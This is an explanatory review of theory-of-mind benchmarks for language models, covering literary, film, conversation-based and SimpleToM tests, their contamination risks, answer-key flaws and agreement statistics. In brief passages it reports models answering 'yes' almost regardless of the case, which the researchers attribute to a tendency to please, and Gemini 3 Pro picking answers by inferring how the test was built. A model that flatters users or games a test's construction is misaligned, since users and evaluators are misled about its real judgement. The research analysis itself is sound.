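Four literature experts picked out the part of each reader's comment on a book that described a belief, intention, emotion or desire. GPT-4o rewrote that part as a full sentence, which became the correct answer, and drafted questions for it. The experts chose the best question, and GPT-4o supplied three wrong options. Each correct answer therefore reflects one reader's interpretation. When two annotators checked 100 comments, they judged 80% accurate, 13% debatable but consistent with the book, and 7% wrong.

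To find out how much a character's history matters, Zhou, Wang and colleagues gave 150 of the questions, from five novels, to eight people with or studying for doctorates. One person who had read the novel and one who hadn't answered each question. They answered first with a minimal excerpt and then with about 2,000 tokens of the surrounding text. Three models answered the same questions:

| | Minimal excerpt | Longer excerpt |
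|---|---|---|
| People who had read the novel | 59.3% | 62.0% |
| People who had not | 41.3% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o | 47.3% | 42.0% |
| o1 | 51.3% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 54.0% | 48.7% |

People who had read the novel scored 18 points higher than those who hadn't when given the minimal excerpt, and 13 points higher when given the longer one. This is good evidence that the questions depend on knowing the characters, which a one-sentence story can't test. But people who knew the books still missed 38% of the answers, so either the questions are very hard or quite a few have more than one defensible answer.

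All three models did worse when given more text, which is odd if they were working out the answers from the excerpt. With the minimal excerpt, they also did better than the people who hadn't read the novel. Zhou, Wang and colleagues suggest that the models may have relied on memorized text from the books and from reviews, or may have been poor at connecting paragraphs, but the researchers did not test which explanation was right.

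Researchers read 100 samples of the reasoning that DeepSeek R1 writes out before answering. In 76, the model began by recalling the character's background or earlier events relevant to the question, so it was clearly using what it remembered of the novels. The excerpts also made a difference, at least for GPT-4o. In a second version of the test, where models wrote their own answers, 66% of GPT-4o's English answers about beliefs contained a flaw, and longer excerpts reduced this to 52%.

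Remembering the book is not cheating in itself, since the people who did best had read it too and the questions assume that knowledge. But a model has probably also read study guides, reviews and essays that explain why the character did what she did. It may even have read the comments that the answers came from, since the researchers collected them from the internet. The test gives the same mark to a person who has worked out Mrs Bennet's motives and a model that has read someone else's account of them.

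The comparison with people is also less conclusive than it looks. With the minimal excerpt, R1 trailed the people who had read the novels by eight questions out of 150, which could easily be due to chance. Its deficit of 20 questions with the longer excerpt is less likely to be.

### Film scripts with the names changed

In *Few-Shot Character Understanding in Movies*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much a model remembered. Their benchmark, ToM-in-AMC, uses 1,007 film scripts. The model learns about the main characters from the first three-fifths of a script. It then reads later scenes in which labels such as P0 and P1 replace the speakers' names, and must identify each speaker.

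Two people correctly identified 88% of the speakers in 11 films they had not seen. They needed information from earlier scenes for 311 of the 335 scenes they read, so the test requires some knowledge of the characters.

For the memory check, GPT-4 had to identify the speakers from a list of the characters' real names, without earlier scenes or character descriptions. It scored 69.2%, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common answer. Yu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had trained extensively on the films. They then removed the titles and replaced the main characters' names with common ones such as David and Emily. With these changes and 20 solved scenes from the same film to learn from, GPT-4 scored 67.8%, about the same as in the memory check.

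GPT-4 also wrote descriptions of each character's personality, beliefs, emotions, desires and intentions, then identified the speakers from those descriptions, scoring 68.2%. When it wrote the descriptions from scenes with the real names, the score rose only to 70.7%. When it wrote them from memory alone, it scored 67.4%, so its memory of the films was nearly as useful as reading the scenes.

Changing the characters' names does not fully disguise a film. The 11 films included *King Kong* and *Aliens*, and a scene with a giant ape is recognisable even with new names. A model that recognises the film can match "Emily" to the original character and answer from memory, so the 67.8% may still include some recall. Yu and colleagues also kept each character's gender when they changed the names, which created another shortcut because many of the films have only one woman among the main characters.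 They acknowledge that female characters can be identified without any earlier scenes.

It is also debatable how much of this task is theory of mind. It comes from *TVShowGuess* (2022), a similar test with television scripts, which lists personality, memories, facts about the characters and the way they talk as clues. You can often tell who is speaking from a catchphrase. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4 did worse without the descriptions of desires and intentions, which suggests that information about mental states helps, but a correct guess doesn't show that the model used it.

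### Short films that models are less likely to know

A simpler answer to the memory problem is to use films that few people have written about. *MOMENTS* (Villa-Cueva, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses 168 short films from a YouTube channel. Earlier tests had found that language models knew very little about films from this source compared with the sitcom *Friends*. The films last about 15 minutes on average and have human actors, so a model can use faces, gestures and tones of voice as well as words. One question is why an old man gives a bearded man a beer and leaves the cabin. The answer is that he wants the bearded man to follow him so they can talk outside.

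Sixteen annotators watched the films and wrote 2,335 questions. Writing good wrong answers was the main difficulty. In a pilot, small models answered 55–61% of the questions correctly when given only the question and its four options. Villa-Cueva and colleagues therefore built a check into the writing tool. Whenever an annotator submitted three wrong options, a version of GPT-4o tried to answer the question six times without the film, with the options in a different order each time. The tool flagged the options if the model was right at least five times, which would happen by pure guessing only about 0.5% of the time.

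The check worked fairly well. The table shows how four small models did on the finished benchmark as they received more of the scene:

| Model | Question and options only | With the dialogue | With dialogue and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 40.1% | 45.6% | 52.0% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 36.3% | 45.4% | 51.8% |
| LongVA-7B | 34.9% | 41.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5 VL 7B | 36.1% | 38.4% | 44.3% |

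Guessing would score 25%, so the options still contain clues, or the models can sometimes use common sense to infer what people are likely to want. LLaVA-Video-7B scored 27 points above guessing, and 15 of those points came without any dialogue. The blind test is also weak evidence against contamination. A model that knew the films well should have been able to answer without watching, but the questions describe people as "the old man" or "the woman with the ponytail" and seldom identify the film.

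Three people who each answered 100 of the questions averaged 86.3%. The best model in the study, the much larger LLaVA-Video-72B, scored 67.7% on short clips and 66.0% when it received the film from the beginning. With dialogue alone, it scored 62.1% on the clips, so it got little from the actors' faces and movements. This is partly because the models received only 64 evenly spaced frames per question, which could easily miss a glance.

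All of these were open models from 2025 or earlier. *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* (2025) later tested newer Google models on MoMentS with a prompt that asks them to consider what is visible, then what is happening, then which social norms apply. The prompt raised the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash by 5.0 and 6.5 points. A score from a plain prompt may therefore understate what such models can do with film.

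Using obscure films keeps a benchmark small, because someone has to find and watch them. *MovieGraph-ToM* instead uses long film narratives. According to *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026), it has 65,600 questions about 30 feature films. That is nearly 2,200 questions per film, compared with about 14 in MoMentS. Feature films tend to have reviews, plot summaries and fan discussions online, so a model that has memorized details of one film could have an advantage on thousands of questions.

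## Tests built from recorded conversations and interactions

Researchers who build tests from recorded conversations have to work out the right answers afterwards, because a recording of a phone call captures only what the speakers say. Nobody decided what the speakers believe, the way a filmmaker decides a character's motives.

### Labelling a telephone call

Common-ToM uses four calls from CALLHOME, a 1997 collection of 120 unscripted conversations between close friends or relatives on topics of their choice. Soubki, Murzaku and colleagues (2024) present Common-ToM in *Views Are My Own, but Also Yours* as the first theory of mind dataset to use naturally occurring spoken conversations.

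Soubki and colleagues' questions concern common ground, which is roughly what the people in a conversation take each other to accept. They give each speaker a separate common ground, made up of what that person thinks both speakers accept. This allows a speaker to be mistaken about it, which would be impossible if common ground were the beliefs the speakers actually share, as philosophers sometimes define it. If Ann thinks that she and Bob both accept that the shop is shut, she believes that Bob believes it, so her common ground contains a second-order belief.

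The labels come from an earlier project. Markowska, Taghizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Common Ground*, had annotators break each utterance into propositions and replace the pronouns. "I thought I was going to get to see everybody" becomes three propositions: A thought A was going to get to see everybody, A was going to get to see everybody, and A got to see everybody. The annotators then labelled each proposition twice for each speaker:

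| What the label describes | Possible labels |
|---|---|
| The speaker's belief | Certainly true, possibly true, certainly not true, no belief expressed |
| The speaker's common ground | Just added, already there, rejected |

To do this, the annotators had to read ahead. In one call, A asks whether B has been "leading the life of Reilly", and B says not really. B knew this all along, so the annotators marked B as disbelieving the proposition from the moment A asked. They changed A's label only after B replied.

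### The smoking exchange

In another call, A asks, "And now are you not smoking?" and B replies, "No. I am smoking." The proposition to label is "B is now not smoking", which B's reply denies. Soubki and colleagues added a label for propositions that had not yet reached the common ground, which gives:

| | When A asks | After B replies |
|---|---|---|
| A's belief | None expressed | Certainly not true |
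| B's belief | Certainly not true | Certainly not true |
| Common ground, for both speakers | Not yet labelled | Rejected |

A program turns these labels into yes/no questions. It compares each first-order question with the speaker's belief label, and a speaker who is certain of something also counts as believing it possible. For a second-order question about what B thinks A believes, it checks both A's belief label and B's common ground. For instance, if the question is whether B thinks A believes something is certainly *not* true, B's common ground has to show that the proposition was rejected.

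| Question about "B is now not smoking" | When A asks | After B replies |
|---|---|---|
| Does A believe it is certainly not true? | No | Yes |
| Does B believe that A believes it is certainly not true? | No | Yes |
| Does B believe that A believes that B believes it is certainly not true? | Yes | Yes |

Soubki and colleagues print the answers in the first two rows. Those in the last row follow from their published code, where the "yes" in the middle column looks like a mistake. A has just asked whether B is smoking, so B has no reason to think that A already knows. Markowska and colleagues make the same point about the "life of Reilly" example, where B is certain that A does not yet know the answer. The error arises because, for third-order questions, the code treats a proposition with no common-ground label as one the speakers rejected. Judging by the published counts of label combinations,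 this affects only about 18 questions, too few to change any score noticeably. But it shows how easily a rule for nested beliefs can produce wrong answers from correct labels.

Each proposition yields 18 questions at each chosen moment, one for each combination of three orders, two starting speakers and three degrees of certainty. Both speakers accept most propositions in a friendly chat, so Soubki and colleagues kept only a tenth of these accepted propositions. This left 7,374 questions.

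Even after this selection, the labels give both speakers the same belief in about 84% of the questions. A model can therefore get most of Common-ToM right by following what the callers have agreed on, without tracking each caller's beliefs separately. Sclar and colleagues had the same problem with their random stories, and real conversation seems to contain no more disagreement about the facts than those stories do.

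### What the Common-ToM scores show

Three of the four calls serve as training material and the fourth as the test. The results are from 2023 models and are now of historical interest:

| System | Accuracy on the test call |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 57.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 60.6% |
| GPT-4 | 63.4% |
| Mistral-7B, trained on the other three calls | 64.0% |
| ReCoG, which predicts belief labels explicitly | 71.0% |
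| People | 80.0% |

Always answering "no" would have scored 54%, barely less than GPT-3.5 did. GPT-4 did slightly worse than the best small model that Soubki and Rambow later trained.

ReCoG uses a small language model to predict each speaker's belief label, then applies rules to derive the common ground and the answer. Soubki and colleagues conclude that a system needs an explicit model of beliefs to converse naturally. But ReCoG answers the questions with the same rules that produced the answer key. GPT-4 had to answer without those rules, one of which counts anyone who is certain of something as also believing it possible. Part of ReCoG's lead may therefore come from having the test's conventions built in.

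The human score is also uncertain. Two graduate students answered 30 questions each and got 48 of the 60 right (80%), which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 88%. That range includes ReCoG's 71%. No question went to both students, so when one disagreed with the key, there was no second answer to help determine which was wrong. All 2,104 test questions come from one phone call, so a system that happened to handle those two speakers well would get a score that overstates its general ability.

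### Inferring a state of mind in DialToM

DialToM uses more emotionally charged conversations, drawn from counselling, support and persuasion. Yadav and colleagues cut the transcripts into excerpts of around 200 words and had GPT-4o describe what one speaker believed, wanted, intended, felt and knew, and how much that speaker trusted the other. For each of these, GPT-4o wrote three misleading answers and one that it was told to make as accurate as possible. The answer counted as correct therefore also began as a language model's interpretation of the conversation, which human verifiers then approved.

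DialToM has two kinds of question. In an inference question, the model reads the excerpt and picks the best description of a mental state, such as the client's emotion. In a continuation question, the model sees the six descriptions but not the conversation. One of the four options is what the speakers actually said next, and GPT-4o wrote the other three.

Based on the verifiers' judgements, Yadav and colleagues kept 999 of 1,200 inference questions (83%) and 523 of 1,000 continuation questions (52%). They report the continuation rate as 54%, which is the average of the rates for the three kinds of conversation, including only 34% for counselling.

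The scores below are ranges across the three kinds of conversation. Guessing would score 25% on either kind of question.

| Model | Inference questions | Continuation questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98–99% | 80–87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92–97% | 20–38% |
| GPT-5 | 93–95% | 15–17% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97–99% | 10–12% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93–94% | 6–13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27–35% | 7–17% |

Most of the 14 models scored at least 80% on inference but near or below chance on continuations. Gemini 3 Pro averaged about 83% on continuations. Yadav and colleagues conclude that most models can name a mental state but can't use it to predict what someone will do.

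Three lay participants answered 900 of the inference questions and scored only 24% to 32%. They nearly always gave the same answer as one another, right or wrong. On 657 questions, at least two of them were wrong, usually all three, and they almost always chose the same wrong option. Yadav and colleagues attribute the low scores to hard material, wandering attention and good distractors. Strong distractors could produce some of this pattern. So could an answer key that no longer matched the order of the options, since people who agreed on everything would then be right about a quarter of the time. Until someone rules that out, the scores are poor evidence that models read these conversations better than people do.

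### Choosing a continuation without the conversation

GPT-4.1 got 8 of the 136 counselling continuations right. Guessing would have given about 34, so the model systematically favoured the wrong options.

One possible explanation is the way the items were written. GPT-4o wrote both the mental-state profiles and the wrong continuations, while the right continuation is transcribed from a real conversation. In one counselling item, the client believes that drinking is hard to avoid in social settings and wants to fit in. In the real continuation, the counsellor struggles to phrase a question about friends and alcohol, and the client answers, "I guess, I mean, since it's just there." In one of GPT-4o's versions, the counsellor asks directly whether peer pressure makes it hard to say no, and the client agrees. This version matches the profile at least as well as the real one.

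Other items seem impossible to answer without the conversation. In a persuasion example, one person asks another to give part of their pay to Save the Children. The persuadee thinks well of the charity and intends to give a dollar. All four possible continuations are about the good the charity does. The real one is almost certainly the persuadee's memory of a church group collecting coins, because the persuadee had just said they had heard of the charity since childhood. The profile doesn't mention childhood or give any other reason to choose that continuation over the other three.

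Yadav and colleagues argue that the items are "entirely unambiguous" to specialists, because a professional counsellor correctly answered all 20 in a sample of counselling items. A co-author with experience of assessing such dialogues got 16, as did Gemini 3 Pro. The counsellor's score, with a 95% confidence interval starting at 83%, shows that many of the counselling items can be solved from the profile. But it is not good evidence that the items are unambiguous, because the two experts differed on four of the 20 and neither tried any from the other two kinds of conversation.

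The researchers also gave three models 100 of the items with the conversation restored. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 28% to 65%, so the missing dialogue was a large part of its difficulty. GPT-5 reached only 22.5% and Mistral 24B 16%. Yadav and colleagues take this to mean that those two models lack the ability, whatever the context. The low scores could also arise if the models tended to choose tidy, machine-written dialogue. Having people write the wrong continuations, or having GPT-4o paraphrase the right one, would help separate the two explanations.

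Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning suggests that a model can also succeed by inferring how the test was built instead of reasoning about the client. In one published excerpt, it chooses between the options on the grounds that the profile in datasets like this is usually an interpretation of the correct segment. That inference is sensible, but the excerpt is a single example, and others show the model comparing each option with the client's beliefs and wishes.

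Yadav and colleagues hid the option letters in Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning and gave it to Mistral 24B, a weaker model, whose counselling score rose from 6% to 60%. GPT-5's reasoning raised the score to only 7%. They regard the gain from Gemini's reasoning as a sign that the reasoning transfers. However, the text still described the content of the chosen option, so Mistral may have needed only to find the option that matched.

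### Conversations with an assigned task

Unlike the CALLHOME callers, who only had to talk, the participants in most other recorded material had a task, which narrows the conversation but gives researchers more information about it. An early example is MindCraft (Bara, CH-Wang and Chai, 2021), which records the written messages of people who have to exchange information while playing the building game Minecraft.

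*NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses 395 negotiations in which two people play neighbours at a campsite and divide up food, water and firewood. After each round, the model has to identify which item each person wants most, second most and least, and what each thinks the other's order is. It also has to identify the intention behind each utterance, such as building rapport or appealing to fairness. The best GPT-4 result in 2024 was 63% on desires and 58% on beliefs, against 91% for people on both. GPT-4's score on desires varied with the wording of the question, from 63% when one prompt covered all three preferences to 40% when they were requested separately and 20% when a ranking was requested.

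In the published example, each person's belief about the other's preferences always matches the preferences the other appears to have. If that holds generally, the belief questions test little that the desire questions don't, and the benchmark rarely contains a false belief, although bluffing is a normal part of bargaining.

For *RecToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2025) chose 336 conversations in which one person recommends films to another. In 253 of them, the recipient turns down at least one film before accepting another, so opinions develop during the conversation. The 20,524 questions cover whether the recipient is likely to watch a film, what the recommender believes about the recipient's attitude, what each utterance is for, and what each speaker will do next.

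People scored 97–98% on the questions about beliefs and desires, but only 60–64% when they had to sort utterances into 10 or 16 fine-grained intentions, with more than one allowed. GPT-4o scored 75% on beliefs, 92% on desires and 29–33% on fine-grained intentions. The models' apparent weakness on intentions is therefore partly due to categories that people can't apply consistently either.

All five models did worse than guessing when asked whether a proposed strategy would be effective. They answered "yes" roughly 85–99% of the time, although the published error rates imply that about two thirds of the correct answers are "no". Li and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to please. A strategy the speaker didn't use might also have worked, which would make some of those "yes" answers reasonable. But people scored 96–97%, so they evidently found a way to tell the cases apart.

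In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz used conversations from a search exercise. One person looked for coloured boxes in a building while a director elsewhere gave instructions from a deliberately incomplete map. For six pairs, a camera on the searcher's head recorded where she was and what she saw. Two annotators wrote down each person's beliefs, goals and commitments after every utterance, first from the dialogue alone and then with the video. Three language models did the same from the transcripts.

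The annotators' own earlier labels had 1,577 discrepancies with the labels made with the video, compared with 1,238 for o3-mini, 1,265 for the small model Gemma and 3,396 for Claude Sonnet 4. These figures are not a reliable ranking, because each model counted the discrepancies in its own labels and Claude counted those in the annotators' labels. When the researchers checked the counts for one dialogue by hand, 88% of the errors that o3-mini had found in its own labels were real, but only 52% of those that Claude had found in the annotators' labels were.

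*WildToM*, which is still a draft, has 889 questions about 290 video clips of friends, families, colleagues and strangers. People and AI systems wrote the questions together by taking the perspective of someone in the scene, and annotators then corrected them. In the draft results, the team's own system scored 72.7% on the multiple-choice questions, and the best other model, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 62.1%.

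### Nobody observes the belief

Researchers cannot check what B thought when A asked about smoking as directly as they could check that Sam's bag contains popcorn. They have to rely on someone's inference, participants' own reports, or facts set by the task.

Most of these benchmarks rely on annotators, who can label any recording, however old. But the annotators have much the same evidence as the model, so a high score shows only that the model interprets a conversation as they did. If B was joking about smoking, every careful reader could make the same mistake. The search dialogues suggest how often this happens. The two annotators who worked without the video resolved all their disagreements. In the 173-utterance dialogue that the researchers checked by hand, their agreed labels still differed from those made with the video in at least 98 places.

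Participants know things about their own thoughts that no annotator can know, but they can also forget, make their motives sound better than they were, or prefer not to admit that they were annoyed. Asking them during the interaction reduces forgetting, and a game like Minecraft is easy to pause for questions. But a player who has just been asked what her partner believes will probably pay more attention to her partner's beliefs from then on. The people in DialToM's persuasion conversations filled in personality questionnaires, but these self-reports don't show what they thought of any particular remark.

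Before the camping negotiations began, the organisers assigned each participant an order of preference, which provides a record of their priorities that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. If someone whose assigned priority was firewood kept insisting on food in order to have something to trade, the assigned order would expose the bluff, and a question about what the other person believes would then be about a false belief. Chan and colleagues based their answer key instead on graduate students' judgements of what each person seemed to want, given the conversation so far. This is fairer to a model that is given only the conversation, but it removes the one independent check on the labels. In the published example, a participant's preferences appear to switch from food first to firewood first between two rounds, although the assigned order stayed the same.

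Task facts also have limits. The head camera shows which room the searcher is in, but she may not know where she is. DialToM and part of RecToM use what people say next as the answer. That is also a fact, but a person in the same state of mind could have said several other things.

| Benchmark | Material | What decides the right answer | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-ToM | Phone calls | Annotators' labels, then rules | Kappa 0.70 |
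| NegotiationToM | Role-played bargaining | Annotators' reading up to that round | Kappa 0.79 |
| RecToM | Film recommendations | Annotators' labels | Kappa 0.79 |
| DialToM, inference | Counselling, support, persuasion | GPT-4o's description, which verifiers approved | AC1 0.88–0.92 |
| DialToM, continuation | The same | What the speakers said next | AC1 0.45–0.68 |
| Kowalyshyn and Scheutz | Search exercise | Annotators with video | 100%, after discussion |
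| WildToM | Video clips | Annotators' revisions | Kappa 0.66 |

### What the agreement figures mean

The numbers in the last column are not directly comparable. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, at their usual rates. Cohen's kappa is for two annotators and Fleiss's kappa is for more.

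The correction is severe when one label dominates, as in the four CALLHOME conversations, where about 82% of the belief labels are "certainly true". Gwet's AC1, which Yadav and colleagues chose for this reason, estimates chance agreement differently. In the example below, two annotators label 100 propositions as believed or not, and disagree on eight, four in each direction:

| | One label dominates | Labels evenly split |
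|---|---|---|
| Both say "believed" | 90 | 46 |
| Both say "not believed" | 2 | 46 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

An AC1 of 0.91 can therefore occur with a kappa of 0.29. The low kappa reflects disagreement about the cases that a theory of mind test needs most, since the annotators agreed on only two of the ten propositions that either of them marked as "not believed".

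Agreement scores also depend on when researchers measure them. The 100% agreement for the search dialogues was measured after the annotators had talked through every difference, so it doesn't show how often they differed at first. Markowska and colleagues measured agreement on beliefs and common ground after fixing the list of propositions, so their scores leave out the annotators' disagreements about what the propositions were. The researchers also used the scores to decide which annotators to keep.

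### Privacy and old recordings

Unlike tests with invented characters, tests built from recorded conversations can expose private information about real people, such as counselling clients. Yadav and colleagues used public collections whose creators had already anonymised them, then searched the transcripts again for names, places, dates and sensitive disclosures. Anonymisation protects people, but it can also remove details that a listener would use to understand a remark. Callers who chat with relatives also mention other people, who may never have agreed to appear in a research corpus. A researcher who tests a closed model also sends the conversations to the company that runs it.

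The safest recordings for privacy are those that researchers have already published with permission, but models are also most likely to have trained on them. CALLHOME dates from 1997, the search exercise from 2010, the film recommendations from 2018 and the camping negotiations from 2021. According to *Video-Only ToM* (2026), WildToM's published examples come from Social-IQ, a dataset of interactions on YouTube. Chan and colleagues considered a leak of the camping negotiations unlikely, and the XToM team could not get two models to reproduce NegotiationToM items, though that failure is weak evidence that the models had not trained on them.

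Old conversations are a particular risk for DialToM's continuation questions. Only the right option appears word for word in a public dataset, so a model could choose it because it was familiar. Most models evidently didn't, since they scored no better than chance.

To test whether Gemini 3 Pro was reciting the dialogue from memory, Yadav and colleagues changed the profiles to contradict the real continuation and added the option "none of the above". Gemini 3 Pro chose that option 80–95% of the time. This is good evidence against recitation, because a model that simply recited the dialogue would have kept choosing the real continuation. It is weaker evidence that memory didn't help when the profile and the real continuation matched. The test also isn't a demanding test of reasoning, since Mistral 24B passed it 97–99% of the time after getting only 5–8% of the original questions right.

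## Whether benchmark scores predict behaviour in real interactions

Even when a benchmark is built from real conversations, its scores can be a poor guide to how a model will treat the people it talks to. Researchers can measure this predictive sense of ecological validity by correlating test scores with outcomes elsewhere. Psychologists have done this for years with their own theory of mind tests, and the results have been discouraging.

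### What the tests predict in people

If several tests measure one ability, people who do well on one should tend to do well on the others. Warnell and Redcay (2019), in *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, gave a varied set of tests to preschoolers, schoolchildren and adults, and found minimal correlations between the tests in all three groups. Scores varied widely on every test, so the tests weren't simply too easy.

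*Measures of individual differences in adult theory of mind* (Yeung, Apperly and Devine, 2023) reviewed 273 studies that used 75 different tests with adults. Of 93 correlations between tests, 63 were above 0.19, the median effect size in research on individual differences. This is a low threshold, since two tests that correlate at 0.19 share less than 4% of their variance (0.19² ≈ 0.036).

Some of these correlations may be low because the tests are unreliable. The correlation that researchers observe is roughly

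observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

If two abilities really correlate at 0.5 and each test has a reliability of 0.6, researchers will observe a correlation of only 0.3. Yeung and colleagues corrected for this in the eight most widely used tests, but the number of correlations above 0.19 rose only from 18 to 21 out of 27. Ceiling effects may do more to explain the weak correlations, because on about half of the tests with available data, adults scored so close to the maximum that there was little variation to correlate with anything.

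*The theory of mind construct in adulthood* argues that theory of mind tests should correlate with each other at least somewhat, because predicting where someone will search means combining what they saw, what they believe and what they want. The tests often don't correlate, which Quesque and Rossetti (2020) explain in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* by concluding that most of the classic tests don't require anyone to represent another person's mental state.

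There is even less evidence on whether the tests predict people's social lives. Yeung and colleagues found studies of this for only nine of the 75 tests. Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4 three of the most popular tests (faux pas, hinting and strange stories). Yeung and colleagues found five studies that compared people's scores on those three with social functioning or outcomes such as the quality of relationships, and only one found a positive link. Children's scores, however, do correlate with social competence.

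Morrison, DeBrabander and colleagues (2020), in *Social Cognition, Social Skill, and Social Motivation Minimally Predict Social Interaction Outcomes*, compared test scores with real conversations. They paired up 125 men, 67 of them autistic, and gave each pair five minutes to get to know each other. The men then rated their partners and the conversation. They also took a theory of mind test, in which they judged what people in short videos were thinking and intending when they lied or were sarcastic.

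Of 30 correlations between a man's score on this test and his partner's ratings, half of them for autistic men, only one was statistically significant, about what chance would produce. In that one, partners rated autistic men with higher scores as smarter. But five minutes of small talk may not require much theory of mind, and being liked is different from understanding someone. Autistic men with higher scores felt less close to their partners.

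Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019) also document several cases in which theory of mind tests failed to predict social interaction or empathy. At a workshop on theory of mind and AI, the Oxford psychologist Geoff Bird called for researchers to abandon inadequate tests and benchmarks, according to the proceedings, *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026).

### Why a human correlation may not carry over to models

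Even if theory of mind test scores correlate strongly with everyday tact in people, they might not in models. In people, the two may correlate because both come from years of dealing with others. A model can get a high score in other ways, for example by training on thousands of Sally-Anne stories, and that training may not make it more tactful.

Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025), in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, point out that someone may open a door for a colleague after thinking about what the colleague wants, or out of habit. The difference matters in unusual situations where the habit no longer fits.

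A low score can also be misleading. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe a program that learned a negotiation game from records of people playing it and did about as well as a program that explicitly reasoned about the other player's mind. People also rely on familiar scripts for much everyday interaction, so a model that fails false-belief tests could still handle routine conversations well.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* that a right answer from a current language model is weaker evidence about what it will do next than a right answer from a person. We expect a person to reason consistently about a situation, so their answer to one question helps us predict their answer to the next. Current language models are not consistent in this way.

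### Knowing what someone knows, and using it

SimpleToM tests whether models use what they know about a character. Gu and colleagues chose ten everyday situations in which someone lacks information, such as buying second-hand goods or being handed a closed container, and wrote an example story for each. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic then wrote 3,600 new stories, each with two possible next actions, one for a character who is unaware of the important fact and one for a character who knows it.

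Three crowdworkers checked each story and its two actions. Only 19 of 100 applicants passed the trial round required for this work. Gu and colleagues kept a story only if none of its three checkers objected to any part of it, which left 1,147 stories, about a third.

In one story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying it towards the community garden. Each story comes with three questions:

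- **Awareness:** Does the neighbour know about the snake? (No.)
- **Behaviour:** Will the neighbour offer to help carry the toolbox, or keep away and call animal control? (Offer to help.)
- **Judgement:** The neighbour offered to help. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

Guessing would score 50% on each kind of question. The table shows six of the 21 models:

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
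|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest model in the study, so current models may do better. On a sample of 50 stories, people's accuracy fell much less from one kind of question to the next than the models' did.

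The awareness scores don't predict the other scores. All six models are within three points of each other on awareness, but their behaviour scores span 35 points. The best model on behaviour, o1-preview, tied for last on awareness. A benchmark that tested only awareness would make all six look about equally capable.

GPT-4o's written reasoning gave safety as the neighbour's main concern, because the toolbox contained a dangerous snake. This suggests that the model answered from the information available to it without accounting for what the neighbour could know.

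The judgement scores may exaggerate the problem. "Was that reasonable?" can mean "sensible given what the neighbour knew" or "a good idea given the snake". Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on three models, and none of the scores rose above 30%. But because SimpleToM's characters are always unaware, a model that tends to give the cautious answer whenever a story mentions a hazard would do badly on both behaviour and judgement, even if it could reason about beliefs.

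Scores also varied greatly between situations. In stories about healthcare products, models predicted behaviour almost as well as they judged awareness, which Gu and colleagues think may be due to safety training. An average over ten situations therefore doesn't reliably indicate how a model will do in any one of them.

### Prompting and general reasoning

One reply is that the awareness question is perfectly sound, and that models do badly on the other two because nobody prompted them properly or because those questions take more reasoning. Gu and colleagues' experiments with different kinds of help provide some support for the point about prompting:

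| Help given | GPT-4o: behaviour | GPT-4o: judgement | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: behaviour | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 15.3% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| Instruction to think step by step | 62.8% | 39.2% | 77.2% | 39.4% |
| Standing instruction to consider what each person is aware of | 68.6% | 20.5% | 88.9% | 52.2% |
| Instruction to think step by step about what each person is aware of | 87.4% | 86.7% | 92.7% | 77.8% |
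| Reminder of the model's own answer about awareness | 82.8% | 42.2% | 96.9% | 84.1% |
| Both of the last two | 93.5% | 94.7% | 96.9% | 96.5% |

With enough help, both models answered nearly every question correctly. They could evidently use a character's ignorance to predict and judge behaviour, but often didn't do so unprompted.

Yeung and colleagues mention that research on adults makes a similar distinction between the ability to work out what others think and the propensity to do it. The awareness question measures ability, but a user depends on propensity. Gu and colleagues imagine an assistant whose user, an athlete, often eats at a restaurant. The assistant has read complaints that the burgers there contain a banned hormone. It should realise that he probably doesn't know this and warn him. He can't remind it to consider what he is unaware of, because he doesn't know there is a problem.

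A developer could give the assistant a standing instruction in its system prompt, the text that sets its general behaviour. Such an instruction helped considerably with predicting behaviour, but GPT-4o still scored only 20.5% on judgement. The reply is therefore a good defence of the awareness question as a test of ability, but it doesn't make the score a better predictor of what the assistant will do.

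It is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from general reasoning. More reasoning did not reliably help, and a higher reasoning-effort setting raised o1's behaviour score only from 58.8% to 60.2%. A better check would be a question that takes the same number of steps but doesn't involve anyone's mental state. For example, a model could be told that a shop's till has no record that a batch of crisps has been recalled, then asked whether the till will block the sale. If models did equally badly on such questions, the problem would be general. SimpleToM has no such control, but StorySim does, and its belief questions were still much harder for models than the controls.

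DialToM's continuation questions revealed a similar gap, although the format of that test may account for part of it.

### Adapting to a partner

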